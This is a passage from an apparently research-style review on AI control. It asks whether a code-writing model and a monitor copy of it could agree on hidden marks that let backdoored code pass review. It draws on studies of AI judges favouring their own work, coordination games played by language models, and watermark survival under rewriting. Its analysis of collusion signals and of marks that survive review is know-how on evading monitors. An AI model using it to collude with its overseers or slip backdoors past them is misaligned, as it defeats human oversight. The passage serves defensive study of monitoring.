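A model can favour its own work without recognising it as its own, but self-preference and self-recognition tend to go together. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* found that a model's preference for its own summaries grew in proportion to its ability to recognise them.

A model may prefer its own work because that work is better, rather than because the model is biased. With code, tests can show which solution is right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used such tests, along with mathematics and factual questions, to count only the cases where a model preferred its own wrong answer to a right one. It found that this harmful self-preference persisted mainly on problems that the model itself was bad at.

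Barkhordar and Thapa separated taste from bias in another way. They had both authors judge the same pairs and calculated

Δ = P(X chosen | X judges) − P(X chosen | Y judges)

If model X's solutions are better, or just look better to everyone, both judges will choose them more often and the difference between their rates (Δ) will be near zero. In four pairs of models, only one difference was significant. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek chose Claude Haiku's 64.2% of the time, a difference of 11 percentage points. Gemini, judging the same solutions as an outsider, chose Claude Haiku's 63.4% of the time, which suggests that the difference came from Claude Haiku's choices rather than DeepSeek's.

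Much of this seems to come from a preference for documented code. When only one of the two solutions had a docstring, Claude Haiku chose that one 84% of the time. It still chose the documented solution 76% of the time when judging between Gemini and DeepSeek, where neither solution was its own. The prompt had told the judges to ignore docstrings and comments unless they affected correctness. After normalisation, Δ fell to a non-significant 4.3 points, and Claude Haiku chose its own solutions slightly less often than Gemini did.

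A much larger effect appears in Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models wrote solutions to 177 programming problems, and each model then judged whether every solution would pass each of the problem's tests. The measure of bias is a ratio:

ratio = (share of the judge's own failed tests that it marks as passed) / (the same share for unrelated models)

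A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are some of the results:

| Judge | Ratio | Share of all verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7 | 92% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, but also by far the most lenient towards its own failures relative to other models'. A judge can have a ratio this large without making many errors. For example, a judge that overlooked 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' would have a ratio of 20.

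Pombal and colleagues considered whether GPT-5's failures are harder to spot because it fails only on hard problems. They sorted the solutions into four bands by how often all 12 judges got them right. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three bands and zero in the easiest. They conclude that the bias is real. But sorting by average difficulty can't control for a blind spot unique to GPT-5, such as a problem it misreads both when writing the code and when judging it.

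Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 2026) designed a control for a closely related problem. They took questions that a judge got wrong and measured how often the judge preferred its own wrong answer to a right one. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. If the judge is just as likely to prefer the other model's wrong answer, the cause of the preference is its difficulty with the question.

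This uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured in several earlier experiments. On MBPP problems with extra tests, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong programs a 25.8% chance of being the better one, and other models' wrong programs about 15.5%. This 10.3-point difference was the largest among the 11 judges. Seven of the judges still significantly preferred their own code, while the other four showed no significant difference. Roytburg and colleagues also re-examined the claim in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that reasoning before the verdict reduces the bias, and found that it did so only in some cases.

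They tested older models, not GPT-5, so their results don't settle whether its ratio of 20 is favouritism, but they do show that the usual measurements greatly overstate favouritism. It is also unclear how much of this leniency would extend to backdoors. The failures GPT-5 overlooked were its own honest mistakes. A model that writes a backdoor does so deliberately, not because it misunderstood the problem, so a copy of that model has less reason to miss it.

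### Small changes of wording and full paraphrase

If models favour answers they recognise, disguising the author should reduce the bias. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this on reading comprehension. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one its own and one from another model, where only one was right.

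Replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer and, when the answer was wrong, less likely to prefer it. The replacements had a smaller effect on judges that had written neither of the answers being compared, and people rated the original and edited versions as equally good, so a loss of quality can't explain much of the change.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers would be in the judge's own style. They expected the bias to shrink again, but both self-recognition and harmful self-preference rose. Their explanation is that, even with the style the same, the judge could still tell the answers apart by what they claimed, and it chose the one it agreed with.

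This seems to conflict with the normalisation experiment, where removing style also removed the one clear self-preference, but the two experiments differed in both method and material. Normalisation gave both solutions a neutral style, while the paraphrase gave both answers the judge's style. Two answers to a multiple-choice question disagree about which option is right, so the judge can still agree with one of them after paraphrasing. Two correct programs for the same problem do the same thing, so after normalisation the judge may have little reason to prefer either.

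Mahbub and Feng also ran a smaller test on code. Another model restyled Python solutions without changing their test results, and two Llama models acted as judges. When the judge's own solution was wrong, restyling improved its choices or left them about the same. For example, against GPT-4o's solutions, Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 50.0% of the time after restyling, up from 39.0%. The samples were small, and self-recognition rose in a few comparisons. Mahbub and Feng did not test a full paraphrase by the judge on code, so nobody knows whether the reversal would happen there.

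The reversal also calls for some caution. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same reading-comprehension setting, the self-preference disappeared for two of three judges and fell from 35.3% to 6.5 points for the third. Much of the self-preference that the paraphrase restored may have come from the judge's uncertainty about the right answer and had little to do with who wrote each answer.

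### Verdicts that change when the behaviour does not

A reviewer can respond to style without any information about who wrote the code. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected 2,000 human-written programs in five languages, half of them correct. Six models judged whether each program was correct. The researchers then changed comments or variable names, or added code that never runs, and had the models judge the programs again. None of the changes affected what the programs did, so the verdicts should have stayed the same.

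Accuracy moved by as much as 26.7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 34.3 for Llama 3.1 70B. Comments caused the largest shifts. Renaming variables shifted accuracy by 4.3 points on average, and unused code shifted it by 3.1. The average shift was between 7.4 and 8.0 points in every language. Larger models were not consistently more stable. The change with the biggest effect on GPT-4o moved its accuracy by 20.8 points on average, compared with 16.1 for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

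GPT-4o's largest shift, on Java programs, shows what such a change does to false positives:

| GPT-4o's verdicts on Java programs | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that it rejected | 13.5% | 40.2% |
| Incorrect programs that it rejected | 63.3% | 78.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 74.9% | 69.2% |

Balanced accuracy fell by less than six points, but the share of correct programs that GPT-4o rejected tripled. The change mostly made GPT-4o stricter with all programs, much as a lower alarm threshold would. Other changes made judges accept more programs, both correct and incorrect.

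Moon and colleagues also asked one judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write test cases before giving its verdict on Python programs. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points for correct programs and from 8.4 to 4.1 for incorrect ones. But the judge's accuracy on unchanged programs also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%.

This kind of bias makes collusion harder to identify. If a monitor rates a backdoored program as less suspicious when it carries a mark, the mark may be a collusion signal, or it may make the monitor more lenient towards any program. Showing the same programs to the same model without telling it what the mark means would distinguish the two, because only a bias would still affect its ratings.

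The six judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are far more capable. Newer tests suggest that the problem persists, though they measure somewhat different things. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) compared 26 judges and found that those that reason before answering were considerably more accurate. Even so, swapping the order of two solutions could substantially change a judge's accuracy, which also varied with the model that had written the code.

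Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave AI judges two candidate answers, one right and one wrong, and added short notes about each without changing the code. The notes contained no information about whether the code worked, but judges tended to choose the answer that a note favoured. This raised their accuracy when that answer was right and lowered it when it was wrong. On a test-writing task, one kind of note cut a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. The other two judges were small Qwen models with three to four billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest reviewers. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Moon and colleagues' experiment on the leading models of late 2026.

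Removing comments before review would take away the features that affected verdicts most, but it may also make reviews worse. *CodeJudgeBench* found that judges did better with the writer's full response, including its comments and reasoning, than with a stripped-down version. A comment can mislead a reviewer, but it can also explain what the code is supposed to do, which makes it easier to notice when the code does something else.

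## Could two models settle on the same mark without arranging it?

When the red team supplies the mark, the policy and the monitor don't have to agree on one. Otherwise, each would have to guess which of many possible marks the other would choose. Economists have studied how people handle similar problems for decades, and researchers have recently given the same problems to language models.

### Why some options stand out

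Suppose two people each choose a whole number from 1 to 100 without communicating, and both win a prize if their numbers match. The rules give them no reason to prefer one number over another. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 match, so people choosing at random would win 1% of the time. With n equally good options the chance is 1/n, and a player who knows nothing about the other's habits can't guarantee a better chance.

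In practice people do much better, because they often choose 1, 50 or 100. A focal point is an option that people choose independently because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in 1960. He asked students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not make a plan, and the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Each student could expect others to think of the booth, even though it is not an especially good place to meet.

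In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues tested two explanations of how people settle on the same option without arranging it. According to cognitive hierarchy theory, players rely on shared beliefs about which option people favour before they think about it. According to team reasoning theory, players ask what "we" should do and look for a rule that would work if both followed it. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

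A collusion signal based on common habits would have a high chance-match rate in code, because players who rely on those habits settle on something they often choose anyway. Team reasoning can lead them to an option that neither would normally choose.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure of success in these games is the coordination index, the probability that two players picked at random from a group chose the same option:

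CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. Suppose ten players choose among three options, and six choose the first, three the second and one the third. The index is then

(6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36 / 90 = 0.40

The sum of squared shares used earlier for variable names would be slightly higher here, at 0.46.

An index of 0.40 would be poor with two options but impressive with 100, so the normalised coordination index multiplies the index by the number of options. In the example, this gives 3 × 0.40 = 1.2. Random choice gives 1 on average, so these players agree 20% more often than they would by chance. The highest possible score is the number of options, which players reach only if they all choose the same one.

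### Language models in the same games

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models the 28 multiple-choice questions, 14 from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham, that Bardsley and colleagues had used with people. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders of the options. The task had three versions: pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as the partner.

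The table shows the average normalised index for people and for two families of models. Each family's average pools the answers of its 70- or 72-billion-parameter models.

| Questions | Task | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
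| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

When nobody asked them to coordinate, the models agreed far more than people did. Trying to coordinate raised people's scores by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by only 8% to 13%. Most of the models' agreement therefore came from similar habits rather than from trying to match.

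Some of it may also come from the order of the options. Aharon and colleagues found that models often chose whichever option came first. If each of the three orders began with a different option, a model that always chose the first of five options would score about 1.6 over the 90 runs, whatever the options were.

It is unclear whether people or models coordinated better on the Nottingham tasks. Aharon and colleagues report that people clearly outperformed the seven main models on these tasks, and still did better when all the models came from one family. But in the table, the Llama models score higher than people on all three Nottingham tasks.

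Individual questions show more clearly where models fail. Given five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, and the models tended to take the first option on the list. People also agreed strongly on "win money" from a list of prizes, with a normalised index of 4.33 out of 5. Models mostly chose "win chocolate" and scored 2.71, slightly below their 2.80 when simply picking.

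Aharon and colleagues attribute the first two failures to culture. Telling the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham raised the score on the times of the week to 4.74, and nearly every answer was Saturday night. Telling them this did not help with Florida. Asking for the option most unlike the others helped, but the models then agreed on Ontario, the only Canadian option.

Two models can share a focal point that people would not guess. From a list of years, many models chose 1979 because it was the only prime, which few people would notice. A developer who searched code only for features that look odd to a person might miss a mark that stands out to a model.

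### Copies, families and longer reasoning

Models from the same family coordinated better in Aharon and colleagues' tests, because their answers were less varied. A monitor is often an exact copy of the policy, and Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured agreement between copies directly in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models and 301 people to name examples from 12 categories, such as cities, colours and flowers. Some participants only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match a partner. Each model answered each question 50 times in separate conversations.

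| Pair | Agreement without trying to match | Agreement when trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% |

Agreement between copies of the same model was high even when they weren't trying to match. Trying to match raised it for 12 of the 16 models but lowered it for three. Claude 4 Sonnet was one of the three, and its copies agreed 89% of the time when just naming things and 79% when trying to match.

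Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies of a model with no randomness in its output will always agree if they receive the same input. Turning the randomness down to its lowest setting did increase agreement. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy increased agreement by an average of only 1.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

However, a policy and a monitor receive different inputs. The policy gets instructions to write a program, while the monitor gets a finished program and instructions to review it. Agreement between copies fell when Ballestero and colleagues gave each copy a different personal profile, with details such as age and occupation. The 72% figure may therefore be too high for two copies doing different jobs.

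Longer reasoning did not consistently improve coordination either, and sometimes made it worse. Aharon and colleagues tested this by running GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The model often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on a shuffled list. When told that its partner was from Nottingham, it often reasoned its way to 1978, the year the football club Nottingham Forest won the league, although 2000 was a more obvious choice.

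Ballestero and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models matched about as often as other models when trying to, although they agreed less when not trying. The models' written reasoning usually showed that they understood the task, but knowing to look for the most obvious option does not settle which option that is. When the models were trying to match, the share of reasoning that discussed what a partner would expect, or which option was uniquely obvious, was 68 percentage points higher, but agreement rose by only 14 points.

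Both studies mostly used models that are now at least a year old. Aharon and colleagues found that larger models did better in a bargaining game that also required coordination, so today's strongest models might do better in these games too.

### Why a shared habit makes a poor signal

In a coordination game, two players succeed whenever they make the same choice. A collusion signal must also be less common in the policy's honest code than in its backdoored code. If both copies choose `result` because it is the obvious variable name, the policy probably uses it in many honest solutions too.

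Ballestero and colleagues' data show how much this matters. The table gives each option's share of all the models' answers, and the last column gives the ratio between the two shares.

| Answer | Simply naming one | Trying to match | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota, as a car maker | 92.1% | 97.8% | 1.1 |
| Blue, as a colour | 77.5% | 81.5% | 1.1 |
| Rose, as a flower | 70.9% | 93.5% | 1.3 |
| E, as a letter | 7.8% | 50.1% | 6.4 |
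| 1, as a positive number | 5.8% | 78.8% | 13.6 |

If these answers were marks in code, the ratio would be the likelihood ratio. Models agree best on Toyota, but seeing "Toyota" would give almost no information about whether the writer was trying to match, because models nearly always name it even when they aren't. Seeing "1" would be much more informative, because models usually prefer other numbers, such as 7, and switch to 1 when they need to match, as team reasoning would predict.

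Even with a ratio of 13.6, only about 12% of marked solutions would be backdoored in the earlier example of 1,000 solutions. The figures also combine 16 models, and a single model's habits could make its ratio higher or lower.

### From a short list to a whole program

Aharon and colleagues' players chose from a short list that both could see, but a program comes with no such list. The policy could put a mark in a loop, a name, a comment or the way the code handles its input, and each has many possible forms. If two copies had a 72% chance of thinking of the same kind of feature, and then a 72% chance of thinking of the same form, they would agree on both only 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72). The real probabilities could be very different, since nobody appears to have measured either.

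Ballestero and colleagues' experiment comes closer because it had no list of answers, but it still gave both players the category. Two models that know they must name a colour have a far easier task than two that must first work out that colour is what matters.

The nearest equivalent in code is the naming experiments described earlier, in which developers knew which item to name but chose the name freely. Feitelson and colleagues found that two developers were usually unlikely to choose the same name, but the probability ranged from 2.5% to 64.6%. The highest figure was for a data structure representing a maze, where 28 of the 35 developers who had read the description in Hebrew chose the same name. In *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments*, the most popular name for each variable received between 6% and 45% of the answers. Some variables therefore have a strong focal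 point, but many have none.

These developers might have agreed more often if they had been trying to match. Copies of a model would probably agree more than people do, as they did on Ballestero and colleagues' questions.

Unlike a player in these games, a monitor sees the finished program, so it only has to notice a mark, not think of the same one independently. But it would have to distinguish the mark from the program's other features, most of which are there for ordinary reasons. If a monitor treated any of 20 independent features as a possible signal, and each appeared in 5% of honest solutions, about 64% of honest solutions would have at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the two models had agreed on just one of those features beforehand, the false-positive rate would be 5%.

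The monitor would also have to recognize that the policy intended to send a message. The players in both studies were told that they had a partner and would succeed by matching. A monitor reviewing ordinary code has no such instruction, and an unusual name or loop gives it little reason to infer a signal from another model. Copies with the same aims might both come up with signalling, but these experiments did not test that because the instructions supplied the idea.

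In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) found that separate copies of some models could communicate a choice between two words through free-form written descriptions. But both copies knew the game, and Shirnin and Kudelya caution against assuming the same would happen in ordinary code generation.

No general study of coordination appears to have required models to discover both that a message exists and which feature of a program carries it. The experiments also gave the players no feedback between attempts, so they don't show whether two models could develop a convention over many rounds.

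## What happens to a mark when the code is rewritten?

A mark that two models have agreed on is useful only if it is still in the code when the monitor reads it. Developers could rewrite every solution before review, as Barkhordar and Thapa did when they normalised code for their AI judges. How well this removes marks depends on how deeply the rewriting changes the program.

### Four depths of edit

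Choi and colleagues sort edits into four levels to define what their watermark should withstand. The shallowest edits change only layout and comments. The next level renames variables, reorders statements or adds code that never runs. Structural edits replace code with an equivalent form, for example by turning a loop that builds a list into a list comprehension. At the deepest level, another model rewrites the whole program.

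The table applies these levels to the four kinds of mark.

| Edit | Comments | Variable names | Loop form | Reliance on the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and comments | Removes | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Names | Keeps | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Structure | Keeps | Keeps | Can remove | Keeps if it affects results |
| Complete regeneration | Usually removes | Usually removes | Can remove | Keeps if it affects results that the rewriter preserves |

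Comments are the easiest marks to remove because a program runs just as well without them. A program does need names and usually loops, so a rewriter can only replace these, and the replacement may happen to be the mark. For example, if the mark is a `while` loop, a rewriter that tends to write `while` loops would put the mark into honest solutions too. Giving every variable a standard name such as `v0` avoids this problem for variable names, because they then look the same in every solution.

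Reliance on the input is different because it can be part of the program's behaviour. Suppose one solution returns zero for an empty list and another stops with an error. A rewrite that preserves behaviour on every input has to keep this difference, however much it changes the text. Reliance that doesn't affect results can disappear. For example, if a sorting function uses a special method for short lists, the rewrite might use one method for all lists.

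A backdoor is also a reliance on the input that affects results. A perfectly faithful rewrite would therefore keep the backdoor.

### A random walk that forgets its starting point

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied what many small edits do to a watermark in *Disappearing Ink*. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who developed RoCoMark.) Their theorem covers green-list watermarks and similar schemes, whose detectors need short runs of tokens to remain intact.

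The theorem starts with a set of edits that preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable or adding or deleting a comment. Each edit must be reversible, and doing nothing must also be an option. A rewriter repeatedly picks an edit at random, so the program takes a random walk among equivalent versions.

Suppose that a program's only variable can be called `total` or `result`, and that each step has a 10% chance of switching the name. If the program starts with `total`, the probability that it has that name after t steps is

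½ + ½ × 0.8ᵗ

The chance that a program has its original variable name is 90% after one rewriting step, 55% after ten and 50.6% after 20. A program that started with `result` has a 49.4% chance of using `total` after 20 steps, so the final name gives almost no information about the original one.

The same thing happens in a real program with many possible edits. Every edit is reversible, so the walk can get from any version it reaches to any other. It can also leave the program unchanged at a step, which prevents a regular cycle, and a limit on program length keeps the number of versions finite. Under these conditions, the probabilities settle at the same values wherever the walk began, by a standard result about random walks.

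But the walk can't reach every correct program. If the edits change only names and comments, a `for` loop never becomes a `while` loop. The edits therefore divide correct programs into separate groups. A walk never leaves its group, but where it started within the group eventually stops affecting where it ends up.

To deal with this, Zhang and colleagues assume what they call distribution consistency. It means that the detector flags the same share of programs in every group as it does among correct programs in general. That share is its false-positive rate, ε. The probability that it flags a marked program after a long walk is then

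P(flagged) = Σ pⱼqⱼ = ε Σ pⱼ = ε

Here pⱼ is the probability that the marked program started in group j, and qⱼ is the share of that group that the detector flags. The assumption sets qⱼ to ε. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore miss 99% of marked programs. Its likelihood ratio would be 1, so an alarm would not be evidence of a watermark.

The assumption can fail when a detector depends on the structure of the code and the edits change only names, because every program in a group then gets the same result and the mark survives. Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for detectors of local token patterns, because ordinary edits change those patterns a great deal.

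They tested this on 1,620 Python programs with very strong watermarks, running 30 separate walks of 100 steps from each program. If the assumption holds, the rewritten versions should have the same distribution of z-scores as unmarked code. A statistical test found no significant departure from that distribution for 1,557 programs (96.11%). The test would reject about 5% of programs by chance even if the assumption were always true, so the 3.89% it rejected could be due to chance. However, 30 versions of a program are too few to detect a slight departure.

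The detection results fit the theorem. Before rewriting, all three watermarks that Zhang and colleagues tested could reach an AUROC above 0.9 on at least one model without ruining the code. Afterwards, all but nine of 1,280 results were between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance. These are some of the averages:

| Watermarked code | AUROC before rewriting | AUROC after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems, green-list watermark | 0.804 | 0.518 |
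| Changes to real software projects, green-list watermark | 0.612 | 0.491 |
| Short JavaScript problems, idealised watermark | 0.975 | 0.509 |

The idealised watermark was unrealistically strong. For each problem, a model wrote 500 solutions, and the researchers kept the correct one with the most marked token patterns. The watermark still collapsed when the code was rewritten, which suggests that making this kind of watermark stronger does not help it survive rewriting.

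The full theorem covers only detectors of local token patterns, so it doesn't apply to a monitor set up to look for a `while` loop. The part about forgetting does apply to any mark that the edits can change.

### Marks built to last

Choi and colleagues encode a 24-bit identifier in a program's names and structural choices. Majority voting and error correction help the identifier survive edits to some of these. Changes to layout and comments can't affect it because the detector ignores both.

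Voting works only if the program has enough places that can carry bits. The table shows how often the detector recovered the identifier from files of different sizes. The last column shows the recovery rate after an edit that reordered operands wherever possible, such as changing `a + b` to `b + a`.

| Average file length | After eight renames | After changes to operand order |
|---|---|---|
| 42 lines | 1.6% | 41.6% |
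| 94 lines, with stronger error correction | 97.6% | 29.9% |
| 463 lines | 99.6% | 81.6% |

Stronger error correction helped against renaming, but it needs a longer code, which leaves fewer votes for each bit, so the 94-line files did worse than the 42-line ones when the operand order changed. File size mattered just as much when the researchers changed a random 10% of the places. The detector recovered the identifier from 94.1% of the longest files but only 9.8% of the shortest. Most solutions in a backdoor experiment like those described earlier would be even shorter.

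None of this protects the identifier if the code is completely regenerated. Choi and colleagues prove that if a rewriter's output depends only on what a program does, the detector can recover the identifier only by chance. The marked and unmarked versions do the same thing, so such a rewriter would treat them identically.

Real models also have access to the program's text and can copy parts of it. When the researchers asked five models to refactor 250 marked files, the identifier survived in none of GPT-4.1's versions and in at most 1.6% of those by three other strong models. It survived in 32.8% of GPT-3.5's versions because the older model often left some variable names or structure unchanged.

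Two schemes from 2026 try to use features of code that survive rewriting. *SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a code model with rewards for passing tests and for writing code that a detector could recognise. The detector was trained alongside the model, so nobody had to choose the marks by hand. Two other models then rewrote the code. The table compares SWaRL's AUROC with that of SWEET, a green-list watermark that marks only tokens for which the model has several plausible options.

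| Scheme and problems | Before rewriting | Rewritten by Qwen2.5-3B | Rewritten by DeepSeek-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaRL, HumanEval | 0.725 | 0.700 | 0.684 |
| SWEET, HumanEval | 0.798 | 0.704 | 0.707 |
| SWaRL, MBPP | 0.904 | 0.819 | 0.884 |
| SWEET, MBPP | 0.898 | 0.787 | 0.747 |

SWaRL lost less than SWEET in every comparison, but on HumanEval it started lower and was still slightly behind after rewriting. Both rewriters were small models, and their edits were probably mild. SWEET stayed above 0.7 here but fell to about 0.5 in the tests of the random-walk theorem. SWaRL's results therefore don't show how it would do against a strong rewriter.

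RoCoMark, the four-bit watermark by Zhang and colleagues, was tested on more heavily rewritten code. They trained it on code that language models had rewritten, using prompts that became more disruptive over time. With half of the variables renamed, its AUROC was still about 0.90. After rewriting by five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average AUROC was 0.742, and the detector read 75.3% of the bits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

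The AUROC also depended on the prompt used to rewrite the code. In a test of an early version that had not yet trained on rewritten code, the AUROC fell to 0.614 with the most disruptive prompt, which asked for changes to names, loops, control flow and intermediate steps at once.

After one of the models rewrote the marked programs, RoCoMark's detector found 46.4% of them with a false-positive rate of 4.6%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10. But the unmarked programs had not been rewritten, so the false-positive rate for rewritten honest code is unknown.

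In an example from the same paper, three schemes marked a function that adds up certain numbers in a list, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rewrote all three versions. RoCoMark had changed the `for` loop to a `while` loop. The rewriter kept that change, and RoCoMark's detector recovered all four bits. The other two schemes had left the `for` loop alone, but the rewriter changed it to a `while` loop in both. A monitor that treated `while` as the mark would have found it in all three rewritten programs, although only one had it before the rewrite.

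### What rewriting can and cannot assure

A simple program can reliably remove any mark in comments or local names by deleting every comment and standardising every local name, but other differences between programs remain. In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a program. The classifiers were still 91% accurate without comments and layout, and 93% accurate on code with systematically shortened names. The coding habits they detected would not reveal a backdoor, but they show how much information remains that could serve as a mark.

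Removing deeper marks usually requires rewriting the code with a language model, which may change what the program does. *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (2026) compared original and rewritten programs on many generated inputs. For each of six models, 19% to 35% of the rewritten programs were not equivalent to the originals, even though the models were prompted to avoid unsafe changes. The models included GPT-4o and others well behind today's best, so current rates may be lower.

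Ordinary tests can make rewriting look safer than this. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote code to make it more readable, and only 1.8% of unit tests failed (1,070 of 59,489). This rate and the earlier figure measure different things, since a program can pass most of its tests and still differ from the original. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends describing a passed test as evidence about the tested behaviour only. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, rules out a program that can always decide whether two programs behave the same.

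Backdoors are especially easy to lose in a rewrite because they affect inputs that the tests leave out. A rewriter might drop an odd condition that seems to serve no purpose and so remove the backdoor without anyone noticing. If the developer then runs the rewritten program, they avoid the backdoor by luck. If they use the rewrite only for review and run the original, the monitor will have approved a version without the backdoor while the developer runs the one that has it.

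A faithful rewrite can also hide evidence that might have made a reviewer suspicious, such as a comment that contradicts the code or a strangely specific variable name. It may also weaken later testing. *SemaDiff* (2026) points out that existing tests can stop working when a rewrite changes the structure they depend on, even if the program behaves as before. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) found that models wrote fewer and worse tests after edits that preserved behaviour. Their tests often lacked inputs that would send the program down a different branch, where a backdoor would be.

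Showing the monitor both the original and rewritten code would restore the missing evidence, but also the mark. The developer could instead have one copy of the monitor rate the original and another rate the rewrite, then look closely at any solution whose ratings differ a lot. Some of those differences would be false alarms, since Moon and colleagues found that AI judges change their verdicts when only the comments or names change.
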